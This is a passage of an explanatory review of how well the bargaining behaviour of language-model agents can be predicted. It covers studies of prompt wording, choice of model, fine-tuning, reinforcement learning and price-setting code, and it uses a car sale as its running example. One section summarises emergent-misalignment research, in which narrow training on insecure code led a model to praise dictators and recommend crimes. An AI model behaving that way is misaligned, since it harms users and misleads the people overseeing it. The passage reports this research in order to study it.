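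The average effect on accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of change. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points in the worst version. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 for the open-weight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions clearer. A seller's hurried note to her agent could be harder for a model than a polished paraphrase.

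*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found that paraphrasing had little effect, in this case on models' choices rather than their answers. One question asked whether to attend first to a dog in a waterproof coat or to an unframed watercolour when rain begins to fall on both. Across 262 paraphrased questions, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living being first. As with accuracy, individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions while the average stayed stable.

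The evidence that newer models are less sensitive is weak. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 70B lost an average of 5.7 points of accuracy across all kinds of changes, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 4.2. But GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its loss from three kinds of damage to words fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score robots' actions, found that larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to wording. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. Some of the largest effects in the games were in recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20.

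### Which choices are robust

A model's choice is more likely to stay the same after rewording when the model strongly favours one option. Suppose a new wording halves the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing). An agent that accepted 95% of the time will still accept about 90% of the time, but one that accepted 50% of the time will accept only about 33% of the time. Strong preferences may be why Claude 3 Haiku kept splitting the money evenly and Llama 3.3 70B kept contributing to the common fund.

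A high rate with a single wording does not show that a choice is robust. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with one layout of its persona and 23% with another. The persona included an instruction to exploit the opponent for a high long-term payoff, but the payoffs of the repeated game gave the model a reason to cooperate. Prompts with conflicting aims like these may be especially sensitive to small changes in emphasis. Sellers often give their agents similarly conflicting instructions, such as to get the highest possible price and to sell by Friday.

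Rewording or reframing a decision changes general tendencies less than exact rates. Disagreeable agents made fewer deals with either set of words, and o1-mini remained less cooperative than Llama when the game was reframed as a community project. But the direction of an effect can also reverse, as it did when Han and colleagues made the penalties small. Predictions are also less reliable over repeated interactions, because one changed move can alter every later one. A buyer can therefore be more confident about how the seller will reply to her next offer than about how the whole negotiation will go.

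She can also test a prediction by running her simulation with several wordings. Suppose five versions of the seller's likely instructions give acceptance rates of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 30% for the $19,000 offer. If she considers all five equally likely, she should forecast the average, 78%. Had she used only one version, she would probably have forecast 85% or more. The spread also shows that the wording matters for this decision, which she could not have learned by running one version many times.

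## Experiments that vary both the model and the instructions

Suppose the car buyer could learn either which model the seller's agent runs on or what its prompt says. Only experiments that vary both can show which would be more useful to her, and the two largest in bargaining seem to disagree. In one, a number in the prompt had the strongest effect on who gained. In the other, the model mattered but instructions to bargain hard did not.

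### Nine models in a supply chain

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. In each one, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40).

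Every model received the same prompts, which told each agent the rules, the profit formulas and both sides' "patience" numbers. A patience of 0.9 means a side's profit shrinks by 10% with each round of delay, and a patience of 0.4 means it shrinks by 60%. The researchers used four combinations of these numbers.

In the main part of the experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The table shows the buyer's average share of the combined profit.

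| Provider | Strongest model | Middle model | Older model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% | 70% |

The order of the three providers stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, and when the researchers removed patience from the prompts. But the provider's name predicts results much better for some companies than for others. OpenAI's models were within 4 points of one another and Google's within 10, while Alibaba's Qwen models differed by as much as 39. When both agents ran on a Qwen model, the buyer got anywhere from half the profit to nearly all of it.

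### Switching the seller's model

A buyer's share of 91% could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller, and when the same model plays both sides, we can't tell which. Liang and Xu therefore had the three strongest models negotiate with each other, again 240 times per pairing. The next table shows the buyer's share in all nine pairings, including the earlier ones.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
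|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu emphasise how much the buyer's share changes when two models swap roles: 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and 18 for Gemini and Qwen3-Max. But a swap changes both the buyer and the seller. A model that is tough as a buyer and soft as a seller raises the buyer's share in both roles, so the two effects partly cancel out in this comparison.

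The car buyer knows her own agent but not the seller's, so she should compare the figures within a column. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max as the seller raises the buyer's share by 25 to 32 points, depending on the buyer's model. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro changes it by at most 5 points. In this game, knowing whether the seller ran on Qwen3-Max would have helped the buyer a lot, but knowing which of the other two models it ran on would have helped very little.

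The model version also matters. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the seller raised the buyer's share by 14 points when GPT-5.2 was the buyer and by 7 points when GPT-5-mini was.

Judging from Liang and Xu's figures, a model's bargaining advantage seems to be intrinsic, although they conclude that it is "relational, not intrinsic". They describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model against other providers because as a buyer it averaged 67% against them, while Qwen3-Max averaged 60%. But Gemini's average includes its negotiations with the soft Qwen seller, and Qwen's does not. Qwen3-Max got more than Gemini against each seller. Giving each model one fixed number as a seller and another as a buyer reproduces all nine averages to within 3 points, which is about as close as chance variation allows. A profile of these models based on negotiations with one opponent would therefore have predicted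 their results against another well.

### What "90% of explained variance" leaves out

The patience numbers also had a large effect. When the buyer was patient (0.9) and the seller was not (0.4), buyers got 71% of the profit on average. When the numbers were reversed, they got 40%. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides split the profit, compared with 8% for a model's capability tier.

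The 90% is patience's share of the variance explained by four factors: patience, capability tier, the level of demand and who makes the first proposal. Together these factors explain only 15.4% of the variance in the buyer's share, and patience contributes 13.8 points of that, so the 90% doesn't mean that the instructions decide almost everything. Some of the other 84.6% comes from sampling, and some comes from differences between models, because neither the provider nor the individual model is among the four factors. For example, the calculation ignores the gap between GPT-5.2 (38%) and Qwen3-Max (91%) because it puts them in the same tier.

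The published averages allow a rough comparison that uses the models themselves. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 35.6 points, or a variance of 0.127. The nine models' averages have a variance of 0.025, or 20% of the total. The averages for the four patience settings have a variance of 0.012, or about 10%. (This is lower than Liang and Xu's 13.8%, probably because their calculation leaves out deals in which one side lost money.) By this measure, knowing the model would have helped a predictor about twice as much as knowing the patience settings, and knowing both would still have left about 70% of the variance unexplained.

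Both percentages depend on a few extreme cases. Qwen3-Max alone produces almost two-thirds of the variance between models, and without it the models' share would be only about 7%. With the seller's patience at 0.9, lowering the buyer's from 0.9 to 0.7 changed the buyer's share only from 51.5% to 51.3%, so Liang and Xu would have found almost no effect of patience if they had tested just those two settings.

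Patience is also an unusual instruction, because it changes what a deal is worth to the agent rather than how the agent bargains. A car seller's Friday deadline is similar, but the seller's agent would normally keep it secret. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when one side is in a hurry and the other doesn't know.

Predicting an agent's choices requires knowing both its instructions and how strongly the model responds to them. Game theory predicts that a fully rational buyer would get about 91% of the profit against an impatient seller, and about 13% when the buyer is the impatient one. The agents acting as buyers also got a larger share against an impatient seller, but the gap between the two cases was 31 points instead of 78.

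The same change to the patience number in a buyer's prompt could also raise the buyer's earnings with one model and lower them with another. Liang and Xu asked which number would earn a principal the most if delay really cost 10% a round. For sellers, the true number, 0.9, was best on average with all nine models. For buyers, it was best with GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models, but with the other five, buyers earned more if the prompt overstated their impatience.

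Some models did not reliably follow the simplest instruction in the prompt, never to accept a loss. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, one side accepted a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but in none of the three strongest models' deals. Most of these errors came from buyers who misjudged how much they would earn from uncertain demand, a harder calculation than comparing an offer with a minimum price. But in 10% of Qwen2.5-14B's deals, the seller accepted less than the goods had cost to make. So even a car buyer who knew the seller's minimum price could learn from the model's name how reliably the agent would stick to it.

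### Project Deal

In its office marketplace, Anthropic varied the model at random while real people supplied the instructions. It ran four copies of the market at once, with the same 69 employees, goods and interviews. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed. Afterwards, they carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

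To study the effect of instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table shows the main estimates. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect | p-value |
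|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, selling | Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, selling | Price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, buying | Price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions, selling | Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
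| Aggressive instructions, buying | Price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item sold for $12. Among 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the $2.68 and $2.45 figures may overstate the model's effect on price if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

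Average differences like these were hard to notice in one person's results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had bought and sold, and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's results. A split this uneven could easily happen by chance.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items, but the aggressive sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking and minimum prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.275). Anthropic concludes that "model quality mattered much more" than how people instructed their agents.

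This conclusion is too broad, because the asking and minimum prices were also instructions in the agent's prompt. Anthropic set them aside in its analysis to isolate the effect of bargaining style. The aggressive sellers may have owned more valuable things, so the $6 doesn't prove that a higher asking price would have raised the final price of a given item. But someone who only wants to predict the price doesn't need to know the reason. They could have learned the seller's minimum price from the prompt, but not from the model's name.

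Project Deal gives good evidence that the model mattered, but its results don't rule out an effect of bargaining style that was at least as large. A p-value of 0.778 for an estimate of $0.56 implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, and the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus is well inside that range. Aggressive instructions could also have changed an item's chance of selling by anything from −8 to +18 percentage points, a range that includes the estimated 6.6-point benefit of an Opus seller.

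### The apparent clash with the used-car study

Imas and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their used-car negotiations, who wrote the prompt explained 73% of the variation in outcomes, and changing the model made little difference. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the two results are "somewhat in tension", but both could be right because the studies measured different things.

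The experiments differ most in how the researchers measured instructions. Participants in the used-car experiment wrote complete strategies, and the researchers used the full text of each prompt to predict outcomes. Anthropic reduced each person's instructions to a yes or no. Suppose half of the aggressive prompts and half of the friendly ones are skilful and earn $500 more than average, while the rest are clumsy and earn $500 less. The label "aggressive" would then explain none of the variation in earnings, while the full text could explain all of it.

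Aggression can also have offsetting effects. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, dominant agents claimed more in the price negotiations but deadlocked more often.

Neither study assigned instructions at random. In the used-car experiment, though, everyone negotiated over the same car with the same alternatives, so one person's agent differed from another's only in its prompt. In Project Deal, people also differed in what they were selling and what they wanted to buy. Anthropic's estimate of 2.07 extra deals comes from comparing each person's results under Opus with their results under Haiku. This removes the effect of everything that stayed the same about a person, including all of their instructions. The comparison measures the model's effect well but gives no figure comparable to the 73%. To get one, Anthropic would have had to let agents sell one person's goods with another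 person's instructions.

The instructions probably varied less in Project Deal, where they came from a short interview rather than from a strategy that people had written and tested. An interview also helps people who are bad at writing prompts, so it may have removed much of the difference in skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency. Participants were also trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. The agents did follow instructions about style, and the agent playing an exasperated cowboy stayed in character throughout.

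The models, by contrast, differed greatly. Anthropic compared its strongest model, Opus, with its smallest, Haiku, and the two often faced each other in the mixed markets. Upgrading both sides from Haiku to Opus would have raised the average price by only about 23 cents, because the stronger seller would add $2.68 and the stronger buyer would take off $2.45. Similar offsetting could explain why better models made little difference in the used-car study, if both sides got them.

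Project Deal had 69 participants, against about 300 in the used-car study. Its estimates of the model's effect are still fairly precise because they compare the same people or the same items across models. Its estimates of the effect of aggressive instructions compare different people, so a few unusual sellers could easily hide a real effect.

### Measured splits between model, prompt and sampling

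Neither bargaining study fully separates the effects of the model, the prompt and chance. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, though for a very different task. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination. Software scored each response for the average originality of its ideas, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They then divided the variance much as the law of total variance does.

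| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeat runs | 11% | 34% |

The model and the prompt affected originality about equally. The prompt hardly affected the number of ideas, and a third of the variance in that number came from differences between repeat runs of the same model with the same prompt.

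These figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts. One prompt was a plain request, five added a strategy, and four made minor changes to the plain request, such as different wording or spelling mistakes. The minor changes had no clear effect on originality. Most of the prompt's 36% came from three of the strategies: telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, suggesting fields to draw on, and warning it against generic ideas. If the researchers had tested only the plain request and the minor changes, the prompt's share would have been much smaller.

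The 4% for the number of ideas has a similar explanation, because no prompt specified how many ideas to give. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14. If every prompt had specified exactly 20, most of this difference would probably have disappeared. If half had specified 10 and half 100, the prompt would probably have accounted for most of the variance.

The 11% for repeat runs is also a poor guide to how predictable a single choice is. Each originality score is an average over about 48 ideas, so random variation between ideas within a response largely cancels out. There is no such averaging when the seller's agent makes a single choice to accept or refuse $19,000.

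The variance between models was also three times as large with the "most creative person" prompt as with the plain request. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with every prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first with the "most creative person" prompt but as low as eleventh with others. A ranking made with the plain request would have been a good guide to how Gemini 3 Pro ranked with other prompts, but not to how Grok 4.1 did.

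*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a trust game. It used three chatbots as they were between November 2023 and January 2024, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. A sender with 12 points could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The receiver got three times that amount and could return as much as it liked. The researchers told the chatbots to play as a selfish player, to play as an unselfish one, or simply to play. The table shows the average share of points sent in single-round games.

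| Chatbot | Selfish persona | Unselfish persona |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 49% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |

Across all the games, changing the persona altered the amounts sent and returned about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot did. This is unsurprising, since "selfish" and "unselfish" are opposites and name the trait the games measure. A study that compared "fair" with "generous" players might have found a smaller effect.

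The choice of chatbot still mattered, because the persona affected some chatbots more than others. Switching from selfish to unselfish raised the amount sent by 17 points for Bard and 67 for Claude. Without a persona, all three sent roughly half their points. Someone who had tested only this default behaviour would have thought the chatbots nearly interchangeable and been badly wrong about their selfish versions. Other instructions can make models more alike, as the hostile adjectives did in Keluskar and colleagues' negotiation experiments.

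### Why studies disagree about the size of chance

Two further studies compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of repeating a run, and reach opposite conclusions. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents negotiated purchases in 160 tasks. The researchers repeated the whole set three times. Results varied little between repeats and much more between proprietary and open-weight models. Changing the temperature also made much less difference than changing the model.

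*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested how AI assistants respond when a user argues with them, using eight different models to play the user. Verdicts on the same case disagreed only about 6 percentage points more often when a different model played the user than when the same model was run again. The largest source of variation was the conversation itself.

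This is partly because the two studies score different things. *From Chats to Markets* compares averages over many tasks, where good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If luck typically moves the score in one task by 20 points, it moves an average over 160 tasks by only about 1.6. The persuasion study compares verdicts on individual cases, where luck has its full effect. A dealer who buys hundreds of cars gets an average over many deals, as in the negotiation study, while a person buying one car depends on a single result, as in the persuasion study.

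The persuasion study also replaced the model that argues, not the one that answers, and this may matter even more. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents played 1,049 games in which one agent held some money and another asked for it. The holder's identity explained about half of the variance in the amount transferred, and the asker's explained about 2%. Rewriting the request made no real difference. If car sales work similarly, the buyer would gain more from learning about the seller's agent, which decides whether to accept, than from improving her own agent's messages.

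Those percentages also depend on which agents took part. When the researchers left out the most extreme agents, the holder's share fell from about half to 22%, while the other side's rose to 4%. Every holder was also told to keep as much as possible. The researchers point out that holders may have differed partly because some models followed this instruction more strictly than others, and that a neutral instruction could reduce the holder's share.

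### From a study to a market

The share of variance measured in one of these experiments can't be assumed to hold in a market, because it depends on how common each model and each instruction is. The size of an effect is more useful. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers got on average 28.5 percentage points more of the profit from a Qwen3-Max seller than from a GPT-5.2 seller. Suppose the same holds for car sales, sellers use only these two models, and everything else contributes a variance of 0.10 to the buyer's share of the profit. The seller's model then accounts for 17% of the total variance if half the sellers use each model, but only 4% if 95% use GPT-5.2.

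In that second market, the buyer usually learns almost nothing from finding out which model a seller uses, because it is nearly always the one she expected. But one time in twenty it is Qwen3-Max, and she should then raise her forecast of her own share by 27 points. Whether this information is worth paying for depends on its price and on how many cars she buys, so she can't decide from the 4% variance share alone.

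## Fine-tuning, tools and control code on the same base model

A buyer who knew the seller's base model and full prompt could still simulate the wrong agent, because the supplier may have fine-tuned the model or added code between the model and the deal. Neither change appears in the prompt. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning than for added code, because several groups have tested the same model on the same games before and after training.

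### What 400 examples changed

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral. Each version received 400 examples with different payoffs, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each example contained instructions, a description of the game and a worked answer that calculated the best strategy.

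For the self-interested version, the best strategy was the one with the highest expected payoff against an opponent who cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment. For the moral version, it was the one that maximised

(1 − κ) × (expected payoff against that opponent) + κ × (payoff if the opponent used the same strategy)

with κ set to 0.5. The second part represents Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

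The researchers then tested all three versions on the training game and two others. In their version of the trust game, an investor hands over money or keeps it, and the other player returns part of the enlarged sum or keeps it all. In their ultimatum game, a proposer chooses an equal or an unequal split, and the other player can refuse an unequal one. If they refuse, both players get very little. Each figure below is an average over six sets of payoffs, each run 50 times.

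| Choice | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after the other cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after the other defects | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
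| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o returned cooperation almost every time, but the version trained to be self-interested never did, so someone who had tested GPT-4o would have mispredicted the trained version's replies. Training hardly changed the opening moves but often changed the replies. The car buyer wants to predict a reply, so knowing the base model helps less than it would with an opening move.

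Knowing the purpose of the training would not have been enough to predict the agent's choices either. In one version of the dilemma, the self-interested agent estimated that the other player would cooperate about half the time, whatever the agent did first. By those estimates, cooperating first would earn it about 28 points and defecting about 50, yet it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data included too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

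In the most unequal ultimatum game, the second player got 15 points for accepting and 10 for refusing. The self-interested version refused every time, while the original GPT-4o accepted in 54% of runs. The moral version also departed from its theory. According to the researchers, a Kantian player would propose the unequal split and accept any offer, but this version always proposed an equal split and accepted the most unequal one only 2% of the time.

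A simple prompt did not have the same effect as training. The original GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when instructed in its system prompt to be self-interested, though a more detailed prompt might have worked better. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the dilemma, even without extra training. As a second mover, the GPT-4o trained to be self-interested therefore behaved more like those two models than like the original GPT-4o.

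### Training on the results of negotiations

Reinforcement learning can train a model to negotiate without worked answers. The model negotiates many times, a program scores each result, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer this way, using prices from 802 Amazon products and about 31,000 practice negotiations (60 rounds of 512). They tested it on 128 other products, first against the released Qwen3-30B, which had also been the seller in training, and then against GPT-5.4. Shares of the surplus are calculated only from negotiations that ended in a deal.

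| Buyer | Surplus share, Qwen seller | Deals, Qwen seller | Surplus share, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 24% | 73% | 4% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 84% | 92% | 41% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 44% | 92% | 18% | 91% |

The study's results can also be used to compare the effect of training a model with the effect of switching to a different one. Against the Qwen seller, fifteen untrained models and settings got between 5% and 44% of the surplus, a range of 39 percentage points. Training one model raised its share by 60 points. Against GPT-5.4, a seller not used in its training, its share rose by 37 points, while the untrained buyers' shares had a range of 14. In both tests, knowing whether the supplier had trained the buyer would have helped more in predicting the buyer's share than knowing its base model.

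For one test product, a cologne listed at $70, the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model first offered $50 and raised its offer to the full $56 on its second turn. The trained model first offered $10 and bought the cologne for $30.

The length of training also matters. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the same released model as a seller facing three buyers, over 72 steps. At first it offered or accepted a price below its cost in about a quarter of negotiations. After 12 steps it almost never did, but it still sold at close to cost. Its profit per deal started to climb only after about step 30, from at most 15% of the gap between cost and list price to 68% at the end. Two suppliers who used the same model, data and scoring could therefore end up with very different sellers if they stopped training at different points.

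Further training can also undo the effects of earlier training. Bergemann and colleagues first had two smaller Qwen3 models imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model got 22% of the surplus before training, 41% after imitation and 20% after reinforcement learning. As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97% of possible deals before training, 49% after imitation and 99% after reinforcement learning. The effects reversed because walking away scored nothing for the outcome, even when no good deal was possible, so the models learned to close. A buyer who knows only that a supplier has fine-tuned its agent can't tell whether it will negotiate harder, softer or much the same.

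### The cost of a new version

A university course project was enough to make role-specific agents. In *AgreeMate*, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) trained separate buyer and seller versions of Llama 3.2 3B, along with a generalist for both roles. They used a public collection of about 12,000 conversations in which people divided up a set of items. They trained the models on Google Colab, which rents out computers by the hour, and kept the cost down by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

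Reinforcement learning is more expensive but still affordable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used up to 192 GPU-hours per run, which would cost about $580 at $3 per GPU-hour. Their whole project took about 3,000 GPU-hours because it included many runs and some failures.

Few people would train a model to sell one car, but a supplier can train one and use it for every customer. This is another reason for the buyer to find out who supplies the agent.

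### Side effects of unrelated training

A supplier that trains a model for some other purpose might accidentally change how it bargains. The best-known example of this kind of side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Someone who had seen the code but didn't know how the examples explained it could therefore have predicted the wrong result.

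Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, though they did reproduce it in GPT-4o. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. It can also be reversed with little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it fully after training on insecure code.

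None of these experiments measured prices or offers, so they are weak evidence about a car sale. The game experiments are more relevant. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on prisoner's dilemmas, but its choices also changed in the trust and ultimatum games. It also became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules, which have nothing to do with payoffs. A supplier who trained a model to be a polite customer-service agent might likewise change how it bargains without meaning to or noticing.

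### When code sets the price

Some bargaining agents use a language model mainly to write messages. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. When the agent decides to make a counteroffer, code calculates a lower and an upper limit from the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum price, then picks a random price between those limits. The language model receives that price and writes a message offering it. A buyer who ran the same model without this code would not reproduce the way the agent sets prices. Setting the model's temperature to 0 would not make the price predictable either, because the random draw happens outside the model.

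Other agents calculate their offers. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system by Xia and colleagues in which a fixed formula generates the offers. *ASTRA* (2025) presents an agent that negotiates with another party over how to divide food, water and firewood. The agent uses a solver, a program that searches for the best split, with a setting that balances the two sides' interests. It also follows fixed tactics, such as refusing to concede further if the other side hasn't conceded in its last two offers. Holding firm against this agent could therefore fail, even if the same model would have given in without the tactic.

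The price floor in the car sale is the simplest case. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the model would accept an offer of *x*, and let *F* be a floor that the code enforces. The agent's chance of accepting is then

0 if *x* is below *F*, and *m*(*x*) if *x* is at or above *F*

If an agent's control code rejects every offer below a set minimum, the model only writes the refusal, so even a perfect simulation of the model wouldn't help predict whether the agent will accept such an offer. If the code also accepts every offer at or above the minimum, the code alone determines which offers the agent accepts.

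A buyer who suspects that the agent has a hidden price floor can include that possibility in her forecast. Suppose the model accepts $19,000 in 70% of her simulations, and she thinks there is a 40% chance of a floor above that price. She should forecast acceptance at 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Running more simulations would still give about 70%, because they don't include the floor. If the agent refuses, the chance of such a floor rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69%. The same offer would then have only about a 22% chance of success, assuming that the refusal does not change the model's own chance of accepting.

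Code makes an agent easier to predict if the counterparty knows the rule. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), some of the negotiations are between an agent and a program that accepts any price of $500 or more and rejects a price of zero. The agent knows this rule, so it can predict the program's answer with certainty. A seller who wants to stay unpredictable has to keep her minimum price secret, and the buyer gets a clue to it from every offer she refuses.

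Code can also stop an agent from revealing information. In the three-buyer experiment, Liu and colleagues had a program set each buyer's opening offer at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever the buyer's budget. For a $34.99 product, buyers with budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37 opened at $9.95, $9.28 and $10.45. All three ran on the same model, and the largest budget was more than twice the smallest, but the seller could learn almost nothing from the openings about who could pay more. The model had already learned to bargain hard as a buyer, so it might have opened low without the rule. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a variant in which the program sets each buyer's opening with a probability of one half, so a low opening might reflect either a small budget or the rule.

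Checks on the model's output can also have a large effect. The released Qwen3-30B went below its cost in about a quarter of negotiations at the start of its training as a seller. When the same model played the seller in the experiment with the trained buyer, code intercepted any reply that broke its cost limit. Someone who simulated that seller without the code could have expected below-cost prices that the real agent would never grant.

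The separate effects of memory and calculators on offers are less clear. A calculator would probably have prevented some of the losses in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, where weaker models misjudged their profits under uncertain demand. It would help less if a model calculates correctly but concedes too early. When an agent makes offers through a tool, as in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, only the price it enters in the tool is binding. A simulation that read prices from the model's messages could mistake a hint for an offer.

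### What carries over from the released model

Training can change an agent's offers substantially while leaving its writing style almost the same. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for profit, a trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus in the setting it had trained for, and a trained seller raised it by 35% to 47%. Yet in an example with a bag of salt, the messages before and after training were almost interchangeable. The original seller wrote that it was "happy to offer a fair price" and asked $5.50. The trained seller wrote that it wanted a price that would benefit both parties and asked $7.00, although the buyer's limit was $6.17. They settled at $6.50, so the buyer, which ran on the same trained model, lost money. A counterparty could have recognised the base model from its bland, friendly tone and still not have expected the higher price.

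Some of the base model's tendencies also persist after fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o still opened almost every game by cooperating. Lu and colleagues also had the original and both fine-tuned versions set prices in a two-seller market. When the prompt hinted at keeping prices high, all three charged more than the competitive price, but the original charged the most and the moral version the least. The original's prices also differed the most between this prompt and a competitive one. A forecast based on the original would have predicted the direction of the prompt's effect correctly but overestimated its size.

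A base model also limits what training can achieve. Chatterjee and colleagues first tried a model with one billion parameters, but it kept putting its instructions and strategy into its messages whatever they did, so they had to switch to the larger model. Knowing that an agent runs on a very small model may therefore reveal a weakness that its supplier could not train away.

Someone with access to the original weights may even be able to forecast some effects of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal activity of models as they read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. These recordings could predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. A buyer could do something similar only for a model whose weights are public, and nobody seems to have tried it with offers or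 prices.

### Updates under an unchanged name

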